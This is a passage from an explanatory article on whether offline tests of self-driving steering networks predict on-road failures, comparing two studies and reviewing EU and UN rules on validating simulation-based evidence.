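The two tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In nearly all of these, the network passed offline but strayed from the lane when it drove. In one of them, its error on every recorded image was below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that add up over time.

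They also conclude that large offline errors led to safety violations in all but two borderline cases on short roads. Across the three networks, 74 of the 76 offline failures were also online failures. But the networks failed online in 224 of all 270 runs (83%), so even 76 runs picked at random would have included about 63 online failures. Passing offline was also weak evidence of safety, since the networks failed online in 77% of the runs they had passed offline.

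The choice of thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated that an error of 2.5° would take a car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That figure is right if the car travels 22.5 metres in a straight line at 2.5° to its lane. If the front wheels stay turned by an extra 2.5°, the car follows a curve and, with a typical wheelbase of 2.7 metres, ends up about four metres off course over the same distance. The offline threshold was therefore probably too loose to match the online one. The team reports that halving it still leaves many disagreements, but doesn't give the new counts.

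They then looked for conditions in which the offline test, which takes fewer resources, would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no condition that predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. For Autumn on curved roads, they could predict *disagreement* with 95% accuracy.

These results cast more doubt on passing results in offline tests than on individual failure reports. The offline score was an average over a whole drive through ordinary simulator images, whereas DeepTest and DeepRoad report failures on single altered frames. The study therefore can't show how many of the failures DeepTest reported would have led to dangerous driving.

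### A replication on a small track

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the comparison and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They object that an average over a whole scenario can hide a burst of large errors just before the car leaves the road. They also point out that the simulator's autopilot and the network take different paths, so the autopilot's steering angles may not fit the network's input.

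They trained versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive the Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car, on an 11-metre track and on a simulated copy of it. To make the networks fail, they altered the camera images during the drive with 18 effects, including noise, blur and fog. They then measured the offline error in two steps:

1. They took the images from the last three seconds before the car left the road.
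2. For each image, they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and used its human steering angle as the correct answer.

For comparison, each network also had 18 safe scenarios taken from a lap with unaltered images.

| Car and network | Failures that the offline test detected | Safe scenarios that it reported as failures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 94% |
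| Simulated, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Physical, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 83% |
| Physical, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 86% |

One entry in the published table implies two missed failures for the physical Chauffeur, but the column totals and the text both give none.

When Stocco and colleagues scored the simulated drives by averaging over whole scenarios, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's, according to their table. (The percentages in their text correspond instead to all 18 of Autumn's failures and 8 of Chauffeur's.) So the method of calculating the error can explain much of the conflict between the two studies.

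An important limitation of the new method for predicting failures is that a tester must know when the car left the road before choosing which three seconds to examine. The car may already be far off-centre during those seconds, and a large error is then almost inevitable. The experiment shows that large errors usually come just before a failure, but not that a tester could have predicted the failure from a set of recorded images.

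All 72 laps with altered images ended in failure, so the study has no drives in which the car stayed on the road despite altered images. A tester would need such drives to find out how often an altered-image report is a false alarm.

With the physical car, some deviations on unaltered images were harmless. The offline test reported a failure in 9 of the 36 safe scenarios (25%). In one, the human driver corrected the car's path after a bend while the network steered almost straight. In another, the network turned fully to the right where the human turned only moderately. In a third, the network began to steer left a few frames before the human did. The car stayed on the track each time.

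A false alarm rate of 25% matters most when real failures are rare. Half the scenarios in this study ended in failure. Suppose only one in 100 did, and the offline test performed as it did for the physical car, detecting 94% of failures and raising false alarms in 25% of safe scenarios. In 10,000 scenarios, it would report about 94 real failures and 2,475 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its reports would be correct. This is another reason to audit the reports again whenever the network or the test conditions change.

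Stocco and colleagues also cite earlier work by Codevilla and colleagues, who used another simulator and found that two networks with similar offline errors can differ substantially in how well they drive. This undermines ranking networks by offline results. The replication suggests that a better method might find a closer link between offline error and driving quality, but its evidence comes from one small track and a car moving at walking pace. For a claim about road safety, it is sensible to use offline reports to find suspicious cases and then run those cases in a closed loop.

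### Requirements for simulated evidence

European and international vehicle rules now require manufacturers to justify their simulated tests as well as report the results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as shuttles on fixed routes and automated parking. Its preamble says that performance tests are not enough on their own. Manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, and the regulation provides for criteria to assess their validation results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains".

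The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar services and situations. A failure count from DeepTest or DeepRoad doesn't include that comparison. Even if a tester proved that a network fails on 17% of valid foggy images, the figure would not show whether a human-driven car is safer in the same fog.

Weather tests are still relevant under these rules. The European Commission's definition of operational safety includes hazards from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. It covers cases where a system works as designed but its abilities fall short, such as by failing to detect something. A network that misreads a foggy road fits that description even if its software has no bugs.

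The United Nations has gone further towards common international rules. Its vehicle forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

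Under these rules, a manufacturer must build a safety case (a safety argument) and monitor its vehicles on the road. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. At a March 2026 meeting recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle regulation website, Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A low failure count on altered images would therefore not be enough for approval.

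GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June 2026 proposal to amend the parallel Global Technical Regulation. The amendment would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. GlobalAutoRegs also describes a draft guidance document for both UN texts on how to assess whether a simulation is credible. Further work on the guidance is planned for September 2026.

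These descriptions don't mention image-altering tools like DeepTest and DeepRoad, and regulators may not treat such tools as simulations. But the requirement to state a tool's scope and limitations would work well for them. For DeepRoad, the scope of the snow test would be one early-morning drive in North Carolina, and the limitations would include that trees and cars can disappear from the picture. For DeepTest, a manufacturer would first have to supply the strengths of the fog and rain effects, which the paper doesn't report.
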